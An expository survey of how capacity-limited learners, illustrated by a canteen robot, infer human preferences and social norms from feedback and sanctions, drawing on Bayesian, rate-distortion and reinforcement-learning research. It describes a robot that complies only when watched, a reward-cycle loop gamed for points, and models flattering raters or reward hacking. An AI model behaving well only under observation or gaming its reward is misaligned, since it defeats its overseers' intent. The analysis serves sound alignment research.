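# How agents with limited capacity learn human preferences and social norms from feedback and sanctions

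## The learner's task and the terms it needs

Socialisation is the process by which a newcomer learns a community's norms and comes to follow them as its own. Children, immigrants and new employees all go through it, and robots and software agents need to do something similar if they are to work among people. People rarely explain their norms, so the newcomer has to infer from their choices, corrections and disapproval what they want and what they forbid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), this involves noticing that a norm applies to some behaviour, then inferring what the rule is, whom it binds and when, and what happens to people who break it.

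Every learner has limited capacity, meaning a limit on what it can represent, remember or compute. People are complicated, so the learner has to rely on a model of them that leaves out most of the detail. Work in machine learning, psychology, economics and law bears on how crude that model can be before the learner picks up the wrong norms, or learns only how to avoid sanctions.

### A robot in a canteen

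Suppose a canteen buys a robot to clear tables. The staff want it to work fast, but they also have a rule that no one clears the table by the window before two o'clock. Nobody wrote the rule down or remembers how it started, and clearing the table early would leave nobody worse off. Still, the other staff frown at anyone who does it. The robot can carry plates when it arrives but has no information about the window table. It is the learner in this example, and also a newcomer, because the staff already had their customs when it arrived.

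The canteen's *state* at each moment is everything relevant about it, including the time, the robot's position and which tables have dirty plates on them. The robot picks an *action*, such as moving, lifting a plate or waiting, and the state changes. A *reward function* gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The staff's wish for speed could be written as one point for every table the robot clears, minus a tenth of a point for every minute that dirty plates stand on a table. Clearing six tables with a total of 30 minutes of standing plates then scores 3, while clearing four tables with a total of 5 minutes scores 3.5, so this function describes people who would rather have the second outcome. From here on, a *preference* is what a person wants, written as a reward function. The staff don't calculate these scores themselves, and the function only has to rank outcomes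 roughly as they would.

Some researchers want to do without numerical rewards. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) model people as completing patterns, with each person in effect answering the question of what someone like them does in a situation like this one. They object that assigning rewards reduces much of social life to a few numbers, and that small changes in the ordering of those numbers can overturn the result. The objection is fair, and it is a reason to check any conclusion that depends on the exact size of a reward. However, most methods for learning what people want still need a reward function as the thing they learn.

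*Feedback* is any signal from people about behaviour. A cook gives feedback by choosing between two ways of stacking plates, thanking the robot or pushing its arm aside. A *sanction* is a response that expresses approval or disapproval, as in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024). Below, the term means disapproval unless otherwise noted. Sanctions often carry very little information. In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), a community of language models debates exam questions under a hidden norm of style. When a newcomer's message breaks the norm, the members reply only "No response." A frown in the canteen is hardly more informative, because the problem could be the table, the hour, the clatter or something that happened in the kitchen.

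To learn from a frown, the robot needs a *human model*, which is an assumption about how people's wants and beliefs produce their choices and feedback. A very simple model assumes that the staff frown at every breach and at nothing else. A better one allows for breaches that nobody sees and frowns that have other causes. For choices, a common assumption is that people are Boltzmann-rational, which means that they choose better options more often, and the odds of choosing one option over another grow exponentially with the difference in value.

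### Bayes' rule and two frowns

A learner can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far to shift its beliefs when evidence comes in. It starts with a *prior* for each hypothesis, which is the probability it gives that hypothesis before seeing the evidence. It multiplies each prior by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The rescaled figures are the *posterior* probabilities.

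Suppose the robot assigns a 10 per cent prior to the hypothesis that the window table is off limits before two. Under its human model, the chance of a frown is 80 per cent if the robot breaks a rule and 10 per cent if it does not. At half past one it clears the window table, and a waiter frowns.

$$P(\text{rule} \mid \text{frown}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.08}{0.17} \approx 0.47$$

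The next day the same thing happens. With 47 per cent as the new prior, the posterior rises to 88 per cent.

The two frowns changed the posterior so much only because of the human model. If the robot had assumed that this waiter frowns 80 per cent of the time whatever anyone does, the frowns would have been equally likely under both hypotheses and the posterior would have stayed at 10 per cent. The second step also treats the frowns as independent evidence, which would be wrong if a week-long toothache caused both.

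The prior matters as much. With a prior of one in a million, the same two frowns would raise the robot's probability only to about six in a hundred thousand. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) argues more generally that a learner that cannot get more data needs to start with leanings towards the right answers. The robot's shortage of data comes from its situation, though, and a bigger computer would not fix it on the robot's first day.

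### Three ways to run short of capacity

Information theory offers a formal measure of capacity. Less formally, a learner can have too few hypotheses, too little memory or too little computation, and each shortage impairs its learning of the window-table rule in a different way.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a household robot with too few hypotheses. A person pushes the robot's arm down because she wants it to carry cups close to the table. The robot's list of things she might care about does not include distance to the table, so it takes her push as evidence about something else. The canteen robot would make the same mistake if its designers had provided only for speed, noise and breakages. When it clears the window table at half past one and sees a frown,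 it shifts towards the hypothesis that the staff dislike noise. Bayes' rule does not prevent this, because it divides all the probability among the listed hypotheses, however badly they all fit. The robot can become almost certain that the staff dislike noise, and so work very quietly but still clear the window table early. This is *misspecification*, which means that the process that produced the evidence is not among those the learner considers. Designers accept the risk because, as Bobu and colleagues note, a restricted list makes the inference tractable, and even a much richer one is not guaranteed to cover everything a person might care about.

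A learner that applies Bayes' rule exactly can forget the frowns themselves and keep only its current probabilities, but storing those also takes memory. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) analyses a decision-maker whose belief must always be one of a fixed number of memory states. Suppose the robot has three such states for the window-table rule, 10, 50 and 90 per cent, and rounds to the nearest after each observation. It can still learn from frowns. Starting at 10, one frown takes it to 47, which rounds to 50, and another takes it to 90. Seeing a colleague walk past dirty plates on the window table at one o'clock is weaker evidence. She is sure to pass by if the rule exists, but suppose she would also pass by four times in five if it didn't. One such sighting moves the probability from 10 to 12 per cent, which rounds back to 10. Ten sightings would bring an exact learner to 51 per cent,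 but the rounding robot would still be at 10 even after a thousand. It can therefore learn the rule by breaking it and seeing the frowns, but hardly by watching people follow it.

Coarse memory can also lead an agent to infer rules that do not exist. *Belief formation and the persistence of biased beliefs* (2023) describes an agent with few mental states that tries to decide whether successive draws are independent or follow a pattern. Some sequences of six draws strongly suggest a pattern, but none is clear evidence for independence, so the agent drifts towards believing in a pattern even when there is none. A robot built this way would be prone to infer rules from a week in which people were merely bad-tempered. More memory alone does not solve the problem. Wynn and colleagues gave newcomers a record of their last ten debates, with examples of members using the norm correctly, but the newcomers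 still mostly failed to follow it. They did far better once the experimenters added a component dedicated to looking for a norm.

A learner can run out of computation because the number of possible rules grows so fast. Twenty tables and ten half-hour slots make 200 combinations, and a rule could permit or forbid each one, which gives 2^200 possible rules, more than 10^60. No machine can score them all, so the learner needs shortcuts, and shortcuts have drawbacks. Griffiths gives the example of the Rubik's cube, which can be solved from any position in at most 20 moves. Storing the shortest solutions takes a gigantic lookup table, while the fastest human solvers use methods that fit in a short booklet and take around 50 moves. Suppose the robot's shortcut is to try rules that mention a single feature first. It rejects "Never clear anything before two" because it has cleared other tables at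 noon without a frown. "Never clear the window table" fits everything it has seen, so it stops searching. From then on it leaves the plates there all afternoon, and since it never clears that table after two, it never finds out that it could. A longer search would have found the right rule, but only because the robot was able to represent it.

### What makes it a norm

The account of norms behind much of this research began as an economic model of law. In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2011) asked how a group could keep order without police. Their model has two buyers and a seller who sometimes gets the chance to cheat one of them. Suppose the price is 10, delivery costs the seller 6, and the seller values next period's profit at nine-tenths of today's. Cheating one buyer saves the seller 6. If only the victim then stays away for a period, the seller loses a profit of 4, worth 3.6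 today, so cheating is profitable. If both buyers stay away, the loss is worth 7.2 today, which is more than the seller saved by cheating.

Deterring the seller from cheating one buyer depends on the other buyer joining a boycott, so both buyers have to react to the same acts. Each has her own view of what counts as a wrongful delivery, and neither can observe the other's. They can coordinate on a public classification of deliveries if it is close enough to each buyer's own view to be worth defending. The unharmed buyer joins the boycott out of self-interest. If she didn't, the cheated buyer would conclude that the classification no longer suited the unharmed buyer, the boycotts would stop, and the unharmed buyer would lose her own protection too.

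Hadfield and Weingast were writing about law, where an identifiable body chooses the classification. A 2026 essay by Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell for the Knight First Amendment Institute extends their account to rules that nobody chose, such as the window-table rule. A classification can be wholly implicit, and an observer can recover it by watching which tempting acts people reliably avoid and which acts are punished. Punishment includes mockery, criticism and exclusion, so a frown counts. It has to come from third parties, who act on the shared classification; a cook who shouts because the robot knocked over his own tray may only be retaliating. A *norm* is a shared classification of behaviour as permitted or forbidden, sustained by sanctions. Three other things in the canteen can be mistaken for a norm.

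| | In the canteen | If the robot goes against it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical constraint | A pillar blocks the short way to the kitchen | It cannot; the pillar stops it |
| Habit | The staff hum while they clear | Nobody minds |
| Preference | One cook likes forks stacked on the left | That cook is annoyed and the others shrug |
| Norm | No one clears the window table before two | People whom the act did not affect frown |

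The physical constraint is the easiest to distinguish because the robot discovers it by trying. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds the difference between physical constraints and norms into a simulated world where a newcomer must learn a hidden norm. A forbidden move works as well as any other, and the sanction comes afterwards, so the newcomer cannot infer what the community permits from what is physically possible.

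Habits are harder to distinguish from norms because the two can look identical to an observer. H. L. A. Hart, in *Sovereign and Subject*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), identified three differences. First, departing from a norm draws criticism. Second, people generally regard that criticism as justified, usually including the person who receives it. Third, at least some members of the group treat the behaviour as a standard for everybody, as chess players treat the rules for moving the queen, while a habit can exist without anyone having a view about it. A robot that hums because the staff hum has *over-imitated*, which means it has copied behaviour that neither its task nor any norm requires.

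A single annoyed cook might be expressing a preference or enforcing a norm, and one frown is not enough to tell which. Frowns from several people with nothing at stake are much better evidence of a norm, but a learner that looks only for preferences may never consider that possibility. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) imagine an AI system that learns arrow-making from the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day on their arrows, smoke even the feathers, and on nine foraging trips carried 402 arrows and used 9. A system that worked out what arrows are for would drop most of this work, and would break the village's rules by doing so. The evidence that these are rules is that the others mock the one man who makes his arrows too long and with bright feathers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the term *silly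 rule* for a norm, such as the window-table rule, that people enforce although compliance brings no one else a direct material benefit.

### Four tests of success

Socialisation has succeeded when the robot passes all of these:

1. It complies, and leaves the window table alone before two.
2. It applies the norm to new cases. If the staff rearrange the room and a different table ends up by the window, it treats that one as the window table.
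3. It keeps to the norm when it expects no sanction, for instance when the room is empty at half past one.
4. It still does its own task, which includes clearing the window table after two.

The last test is needed because a robot that stays parked in a corner breaks no rules but also gets nothing done. Li and colleagues use a joint score that counts an episode as a success only if the newcomer reaches both of its goals without a violation, and they repeat the test in layouts the newcomer has never seen. Their evaluation covers every test on the list except the empty room.

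A learner can do well on the rest of the task and still fail when the room is empty. In *NormGym*, the newcomer's reward is its task reward minus a fixed penalty each time it is sanctioned. If the canteen robot were rewarded the same way, it might lose 10 points per frown. Under the earlier reward function, it gains 3 points by clearing the window table at half past one instead of two, because the plates stand for 30 minutes less. It therefore waits only if it puts the chance of a frown above 30 per cent. The robot may have learned the rule perfectly, and it has what Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell call *normative competence*, the ability to detect sanctions, trace them to the behaviour that caused them and adjust. But it will still clear the table as soon as the last waiter leaves, because nobody is left to frown.

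A learner that needs an expected sanction as its reason to follow a norm has not *internalised* the norm. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay takes its account of internalisation from Adam Smith, whose moral person imagines an impartial spectator and avoids deserving blame, whether or not anyone is there to give it. People do seem to behave somewhat like this, since they routinely cooperate in one-off games even when they know they are anonymous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that theorists of norm psychology attribute this cooperation to internalised norms. Habits from everyday life, where people do meet again, could produce some of the same behaviour. A learner with limited capacity may have its own reason to internalise norms, since following a rule takes less computation than working out each time who is watching.

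## Choosing what a limited learner should represent

The canteen has 200 combinations of table and time slot, and a full list of what the staff permit and forbid for each one takes 200 bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with both answers equally likely. If the robot can keep only 100 bits, it will get some answers wrong, and how many and which ones depend on what it keeps. Claude Shannon developed the mathematics of this problem, called rate-distortion theory, in papers published in 1948 and 1959.

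### The least error that a given memory allows

The theory starts from a *source*, which is whatever the learner would store if it had room. Here, the source is the true list of 200 answers. The *rate* is the number of bits the stored version keeps about the source. The *distortion* is the expected loss from relying on the stored version instead of the source. Designers choose how to measure loss. For now, it is the share of answers that are wrong.

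*Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits. For an answer that is "yes" with probability *p*, it is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 1 when *p* is one half and 0 when the answer is certain. The rate equals the entropy of the source minus the entropy that remains for someone who has read the stored version. Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues (2022), in *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning*, set out the two functions that connect rate with distortion. The *rate-distortion function*, R(D), is the lowest rate that holds the distortion to D. Its inverse, the *distortion-rate function*, is the lowest distortion possible with a given number of bits, so it is the one to use for a learner whose capacity is fixed.

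Krishnamachari (2026), in *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion*, works through the case of yes-or-no answers. Suppose the staff are as likely to forbid each combination as to permit it, and no answer gives a hint about any other. Each answer then has an entropy of 1 bit. If the stored version is wrong a fraction D of the time, its reader is still uncertain by H(D) bits per answer, so the stored version must have kept the rest:

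$$R(D) = 1 - H(D).$$

With 100 bits for 200 rules, the robot has half a bit per rule. H(D) must then be 0.5, which makes D about 0.11. However its designers use the memory, the robot will get at least 22 of the 200 answers wrong on average.

| Bits of memory | Wrong answers if the robot memorises some and guesses the rest | Fewest possible wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 0 |
| 150 | 25 | 8 |
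| 100 | 50 | 22 |
| 50 | 75 | 43 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 |

A learner can do better than memorising individual answers. Suppose a robot has one bit of memory for three rules, each of which permits or forbids an act. If it memorises one answer and guesses the other two, it gets a third of the answers wrong on average. If it instead records whether the staff permit or forbid most of the three acts, and applies that to all of them, it never gets more than one wrong, and on average it gets a quarter wrong. The lowest possible error rate for one bit per three rules is about 17 per cent, but a learner can get close to it only with long lists of rules. With two rules and one bit, Krishnamachari shows that no method does better than memorising one answer and guessing the other.

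Getting close to the 11 per cent floor also takes computation. In principle the robot could have 2^100 model rulebooks and store the number of the one closest to the truth, but no machine could compare that many one by one. A real learner will therefore usually do worse than its memory allows.

### Stakes and patterns

People permit most acts in most places. If the staff forbid only a tenth of the combinations, the formula becomes R(D) = H(0.1) − H(D), and the robot can store all 200 answers in about 94 bits. It could also store nothing, treat everything as permitted and be wrong only 10 per cent of the time. That is slightly better than the 11 per cent above, even though this robot would break every rule the staff have. The error rate is misleading because it counts a breach the same as a needless wait.

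Designers can fix this by giving mistakes different penalties. In the example of the 200 coin-toss rules, a mistake might lose 10 points on half of the rules and 1 point on the other half. If the robot spreads its 100 bits evenly, it makes 11 high-stakes mistakes and 11 low-stakes ones, and loses 121 points. If it uses all 100 bits on the high-stakes rules, it makes about 50 low-stakes mistakes and loses 50 points. The best split loses about 42 points, with an error rate of half a per cent on the high-stakes rules and 37 per cent on the low-stakes ones. A learner that uses its memory well is therefore close to guessing on low-stakes rules.

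Whether the robot should remember the window-table rule depends on what its designers count as a loss. If they count only direct harm, the robot should forget the rule, but if they count 10 points for every frown, it should keep it. Designers who want the robot to learn norms have to include those norms in the measure of loss themselves.

Knowing a pattern in the rules can save the robot far more memory than a clever code. Suppose it knows that the staff restrict exactly one table, up to some time of day. There are then 20 × 10 = 200 possible rulebooks instead of 2^200. Arumugam and colleagues note that the rate never has to exceed the entropy of the source, and this pattern cuts the entropy from 200 bits to about 7.6. But the saving depends on the robot's beliefs being right. If its memory has room only for one-table rulebooks and the staff restrict two tables, it cannot record the actual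 rules.

Arbitrary rules compress badly because they have no pattern to exploit. Many useful rules follow from a few preferences, so a learner needn't store them separately. A robot that knows the staff don't want anyone scalded can work out that it shouldn't carry soup over people's heads or leave a hot pan on the edge of a counter. But it can't work out from anybody's welfare that the window table is off limits. If the staff have thirty customs like this, each of which could as easily have gone the other way, remembering them takes thirty bits, and knowing twenty-nine doesn't help with the last. Silly rules therefore take more memory than rules the learner can derive, and they also have the lowest direct stakes. An efficient learner drops them first for both reasons, which is a problem if the community takes them seriously.

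### Aiming at a simpler world

So far the robot has been compressing rules it already knows. In practice it has to learn them first, and it gains little from learning what it will not keep. *Deciding What to Model* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2022) presents an algorithm based on this idea. The algorithm chooses what the learner sets out to learn, called the *learning target*, which may be simpler than the truth.

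Arumugam and Van Roy start from posterior sampling, a standard method. At the beginning of each episode, say a day in the canteen, the learner draws one complete model of its environment at random, according to its current probabilities. It acts all day as if that model were true, then updates the probabilities. Over time it works towards the true model, including parts that hardly matter. Arumugam and Van Roy add a step in which the learner computes the best lossy compression of its current beliefs and acts on a compressed version of the model it has drawn. Because it repeats the compression every episode, what it tries to learn changes as it finds out more.

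Arumugam and Van Roy give the example of an environment with many separate parts, where the first can yield up to 1 point, the second up to 1/2, the third up to 1/3 and so on. Posterior sampling tries to learn every part, while the new algorithm can learn only the high-yielding ones. They regard the rest as negligible, but whether it is depends on how many parts there are. With 1,000 parts, the last 900 yield less than a hundredth of a point each, yet together they can yield 2.3 points out of a possible 7.5. A community's customs may well be similar, with hundreds of small courtesies that matter little individually but add up.

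To measure the loss from a simplified model, Arumugam and Van Roy use *value equivalence*, a concept from earlier work by Christopher Grimm and colleagues. It concerns what a model predicts about the results of behaviour. Take a *policy* π, which is a way of choosing actions, and a function V that gives each state a long-run value. Under a model M, the policy's prospects in state *s* are the reward it can expect now plus the expected value of the state it leads to:

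$$\mathcal{B}^{\pi}_{M}V(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[R(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]\big].$$

Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if both give the same value of this quantity for every policy and value function in the set and every state. If the set includes all policies and all value functions, only the true model qualifies. With a smaller set, more models qualify and the learner may need fewer bits. The distortion is the square of the largest difference in this quantity between the two models. Arumugam and Van Roy also analyse a simpler measure, which compares only the values of actions when the agent behaves optimally afterwards.

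A value-equivalent model of the canteen must include the time of day, but it can leave out the colour of the tablecloths and the history of the window-table rule, since neither affects the outcome of any course of action. Which details affect decisions depends on the situations the designers include. "Don't clear table 7 before two" and "don't clear the table by the window before two" are equivalent while table 7 stays by the window. A robot that can keep either rule may keep the one with the table number, and will then protect the wrong table once someone rearranges the room.

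Arumugam and Van Roy prove a limit on *regret*, the reward a learner loses compared with someone who knows the true environment and acts perfectly. For K episodes of T steps each and a capacity of R bits, with the simpler measure of distortion, they show that

$$\text{expected regret} \le \sqrt{\bar{\Gamma} K R} + 2K(T+1)\sqrt{D(R)}.$$

Here D(R) is the least distortion that R bits allow at the start, and Γ̄ is a cap on the *information ratio*, the squared regret that the learner accepts per unit of information gained. The square-root term is the regret from learning the target. It grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so its average per episode shrinks. The other term is the regret from aiming at a simplified target, and its average never falls.

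Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, so a learner can lose at most 10 points in a ten-step episode. The bound exceeds that once √D(R) passes about 0.45, so it is informative only for targets whose action values are off by less than about half a point out of 10.

The guarantee also depends on things that a newcomer rarely has. The learner needs a prior over environments, and the bound is an average over that prior, so it does not cover a community that the prior left out. Every episode has the same length and starts afresh. The learner sees its reward directly, whereas the canteen robot sees frowns and has to interpret them. Arumugam and Van Roy assume without proof that one cap on the information ratio holds in every episode. Their learner must also hold full beliefs about its environment and compute their best compression each time, so the limit applies to the information it takes in but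 not to the computation needed to choose that information. They leave open how to run the algorithm in large environments.

In *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load*, Arumugam, Ho and colleagues (2023) limit how much information passes from a learner's beliefs to its actions. The learner maximises expected reward minus a penalty for each unit of that information. They simulated a choice between three options, whose average payoffs the learner believed to be around −1, 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. When the penalty was small, the learner tried all three, choosing each with a probability equal to its chance of being the best. As the penalty rose through intermediate values, the learner stopped choosing the worst option, then the second-best, until it always chose the one with the highest expected payoff. When the penalty was very large, it chose at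 random.

The random choices seem to come from the computation rather than from the shortage of information. Always choosing the same option uses no information about the particular situation, so it incurs no information penalty. When that penalty is high, an exact calculation would recommend always choosing the option with the highest expected payoff. The simulated learner instead starts from an even spread over the options and improves it in a fixed number of steps, which get smaller as the penalty rises. At high penalties, it stops while its choices are still nearly random. A learner that was short only of information would form rigid habits. In the canteen, it might leave the window table alone all day, which would annoy the staff less than clearing it at random.

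### What people are able to pass on

Even with unlimited memory, the robot could learn only what the staff manage to convey. *Rate* can describe a message as well as a memory. For instance, *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025) applies the same functions to learners who pass their beliefs to each other through a limited channel.

People can make up for a learner's missing distinctions by telling it things as they come up. *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (Nixon, 2026) calculates how much they have to tell it. Suppose the staff distinguish four situations (window table or other table, before two or after), while the robot's memory separates only the tables. Someone then has to tell it each time whether it is past two, which takes one bit. In general, if the sender distinguishes A equally common classes of situation and the receiver distinguishes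 B, the messages need at least log₂A − log₂B bits per step to preserve everything the sender intended, whatever code they use. In one of Nixon's examples, an agent with 16 memory states distinguishes 781 classes and an agent with one state distinguishes 289, so the messages need at least about 1.4 bits per step.

Nixon's theorem assumes that both agents see the same history and that each of the receiver's classes is made up of whole classes of the sender's. Nixon treats applications to alignment between humans and AI systems as qualitative unless they follow directly from a theorem. The canteen case is simple enough to follow directly, so a robot that cannot represent the time of day will need human supervision for as long as it works there.

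The people who send the messages have limited capacity too. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, models feedback in two stages. A person first compresses values into a judgement, then expresses the judgement as a signal, and the total capacity C is no greater than that of the narrower stage. Cao considers M possible targets and assumes that they are well separated: the right action for a target loses at most ε, and any action that points to a different target loses at least ε + Δ. If all the targets are equally likely and C is in bits, the learner's expected loss is at least

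$$(\varepsilon + \Delta)\left(1 - \frac{C + 1}{\log_2 M}\right),$$

or zero if this is negative.

If the robot has to choose among the 200 one-table rulebooks, it loses 0 for picking the right one and 1 for picking any other. A frown or its absence carries at most one bit, so the floor on the robot's average loss is 1 − 2/7.6, or 74 per cent, where 7.6 is log₂ 200. This floor is loose. The robot can make at most two different guesses from one yes-or-no signal, so it will be wrong at least 99 per cent of the time.

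Cao stresses that more data alone does not lower the floor. That holds in Cao's set-up because every case has a new target and the learner must act on a single signal about it. Earlier data can teach the learner to read signals but give it no information about the new target. A norm, however, stays the same while people repeatedly sanction breaches of it. Seven yes-or-no signals about one rulebook can carry up to 7 bits, enough to bring the floor down to zero, and eight well-chosen signals without noise would identify the rulebook exactly.

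Real frowns carry less information. The robot originally assumed a 10 per cent chance that the window-table rule exists, and that staff would frown 80 per cent of the time if it does and 10 per cent of the time if it doesn't. Under these assumptions, its uncertainty about the rule is 0.47 bits, and the staff's reaction when it first clears the table early supplies 0.16 bits on average. It would need at least three such encounters to settle the question, and in practice more.

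Repeated feedback can't recover information that people lose when they form the judgement. If the hum of the robot's motor gives the staff headaches but they can't tell that it is the cause, the robot can't learn this from their frowns, however many it sees. The bottleneck is therefore a bigger obstacle to learning preferences than to learning norms, because people can want something without being able to recognise it, but they can't sustain a norm by sanctions unless they can recognise a breach.

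Cao also derives an upper bound on loss and suggests that once a learner has absorbed all the channel can carry, further training fits it to the channel's quirks. For example, a model may learn to flatter its raters. Other researchers have reported such behaviour, but the bound is too weak to show that the channel's limited capacity causes it. For a one-bit channel, even with every other term set to zero, the bound allows the true loss to exceed the training loss by 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, however much data there is.

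### How much it takes to agree

Norms involve many people, which again increases the amount of communication needed. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) asked how long people and capable AI agents would need to coordinate and when this is computationally feasible. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) proved bounds for N agents who exchange messages about M objectives. They agree when, on every objective, any two of them expect scores within ε of each other, with probability greater than 1 − δ. The agents update by Bayes' rule and may start with different priors, but each knows which states the others can tell apart. In the worst case, any way of exchanging messages needs on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits.

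Every pair of agents has to agree, so the bound grows with the square of the number of agents. If a robot works with ten staff instead of one cook, the bound is about 30 times larger. An established norm should remove most of this increase, because the robot then learns one shared classification instead of ten separate opinions. The increase returns if the staff disagree about the rule.

For agents with unlimited computing power, Nayebi gives a method that reaches agreement after a number of messages on the order of

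$$MN^2D + \frac{M^3N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2},$$

where D is now the number of possible states. For agents with limited computing power, the time that the method needs grows exponentially with D. Even for two agents with one objective, a shared prior and very lax tolerances, Nayebi's formula gives a number of basic operations with about 19 trillion digits. That figure is an upper bound for one method, in which the agents also have to pass for ideal Bayesians to an outside observer, so it does not show that real agents need anything like as long. A shared prior also removes the term that is exponential in D. A newcomer from a similar canteen would arrive with something close to one.

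Another reason the results for limited agents are hard to apply to norms is that Nayebi assumes every agent can evaluate the objective in any state. In the canteen, the robot could then check whether clearing a given table at a given time is wrong, which is what it is there to learn. Agreement is also symmetrical, so the staff and the robot would satisfy the definition if the staff gave up the window-table rule, but socialisation requires the robot to adopt it.

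Nayebi's result about rare cases carries over better. In the methods Nayebi analyses for limited agents, each agent learns about the others' beliefs by drawing samples from them. If two agents' priors differ by a small amount ν, they may need on the order of 1/ν samples before they can begin to agree, and with many states ν can be extremely small. The theorem covers one family of methods and a worst-case choice of priors, so it does not establish Nayebi's broader conclusion that *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well while defeating the purpose of the score, is inevitable in large state spaces. But Nayebi's advice to keep the objectives few and concentrate oversight on the cases that matter most is sound. If a norm applies on one occasion in a thousand, a robot that meets occasions at random will go through about a thousand of them before it can see the norm at work. The staff could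 avoid this delay by telling the robot about the norm on its first day.

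## Deciding what a reward, correction or punishment means

If nobody tells the robot about the window table, it has to learn from the waiter's frown, and what it learns depends on what its designers assumed a frown means. Researchers have built learners based on four different interpretations of feedback.

| Reading | What the robot takes the frown to be | What the frown changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | A loss of points | Its estimate of all the points that will follow from clearing the table |
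| Label | A mark for the action it has just taken | Its prediction of how people will mark that action |
| Policy comment | A judgement that the action was worse than its usual behaviour | How likely it is to take that action again |
| Message | A deliberate sign of what the staff want | Its beliefs about the rule |

After this one frown, all four robots would be less likely to clear the window table early. They behave differently from one another in tasks with several steps, with trainers whose standards change, and with people who frown for their own reasons.

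### Feedback as reward

Under the reward reading, the robot treats frowns and thanks as points and tries to collect as many as it can over time. This is ordinary reinforcement learning with people supplying the reward. The robot estimates a value for each action *a* in each state *s*:

$$Q(s,a) = f + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

Here *f* is the feedback, *s'* is the next state, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that sets how much a point on the next step is worth compared with a point now. A frown doesn't hurt a robot, so the designers have to choose the number that represents it.

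Rewarding progress can lead a robot to repeat the rewarded step instead of finishing the task. Suppose the staff want the robot to follow a marked path to the kitchen, so they give it +1 whenever it steps back onto the path and −0.5 whenever it steps off. A robot that steps off and back on ends where it started, with a net gain of 0.5 points. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, one such loop is worth −0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.4, and repeating it forever is worth 0.4/(1 − 0.81), or about 2.1. If entering the kitchen earns 1 point and ends the trip, a robot at the kitchen door does better by repeating the loop forever than by going in.

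Researchers call this a positive reward cycle. The staff could remove it by raising the penalty for stepping off above 0.9, or by thanking the robot only when it arrives. Designers could also make the robot less patient by setting γ below 0.5. The point for stepping back on would then no longer make up for the penalty before it, so the robot would never start the loop.

### Feedback as a label

The label reading takes this impatience to its limit and sets γ to zero. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced a framework called TAMER, in which the learner predicts what feedback a person will give for each action and takes the action with the highest prediction. When it receives feedback *h*, it moves its prediction part of the way towards it:

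$$\hat H(s,a) \leftarrow \hat H(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(h - \hat H(s,a)\big).$$

Suppose the robot expects +0.2 for clearing the window table, a frown counts as −1 and the step size α is 0.5. Its prediction falls to 0.2 + 0.5 × (−1.2) = −0.4. If it expects +0.1 for wiping the counter, it will now wipe the counter instead. In this example, the robot stores a separate prediction for every action in every state. Knox and Stone's learners adjusted weights on features of the situation, so feedback in one state also changed their predictions for similar states.

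Knox and Stone give a reasonable argument for ignoring the future. An attentive trainer has already considered where an action leads before judging it, so the learner only has to work out which action the person meant. In one of their tasks the learner acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to mark actions one by one. Knox and Stone assumed that people react after 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, with every delay in that range equally likely, and divided the feedback among recent actions accordingly. An action that began 0.45 seconds before the feedback and ended 0.3 seconds before it gets 0.15/0.4, or about 38 per cent, of the credit. Because the method assumes such short delays, it can't handle a complaint made at the end of a shift.

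TAMER learns quickly. When nine people trained it to play Tetris, it was clearing about 66 lines by the third game. Programs that learned without a trainer eventually cleared thousands or hundreds of thousands of lines, but the best of them had learned almost nothing by their hundredth game. For a newcomer in a canteen, learning quickly is more useful than eventually performing better.

The drawback is that the trainer has to give feedback on the steps as well as the result. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) note that learners that seek long-term reward are easier on the trainer when they work, but harder to design.

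### Feedback as a comment on the policy

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people's feedback depends only on the action and the situation, as a label should. Online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing some green squares. On the first two of three attempts, some participants saw the dog cut across the green squares, others saw it take a safe detour, and the rest saw it take the best route. On the third attempt every dog took the safe detour, and the researchers compared the feedback participants gave for its first step, on a scale from −50 to 50.

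| What the dog did before | Average feedback for the same step |
|---|---|
| Crossed the green squares | +9.8 |
| Took the safe detour | −18.3 |
| Took the best route | −10.8 |

Participants praised the step when it was an improvement and criticised it otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore model feedback as the *advantage* of an action, which is its value minus the average value of what the learner would normally do under its policy π:

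$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

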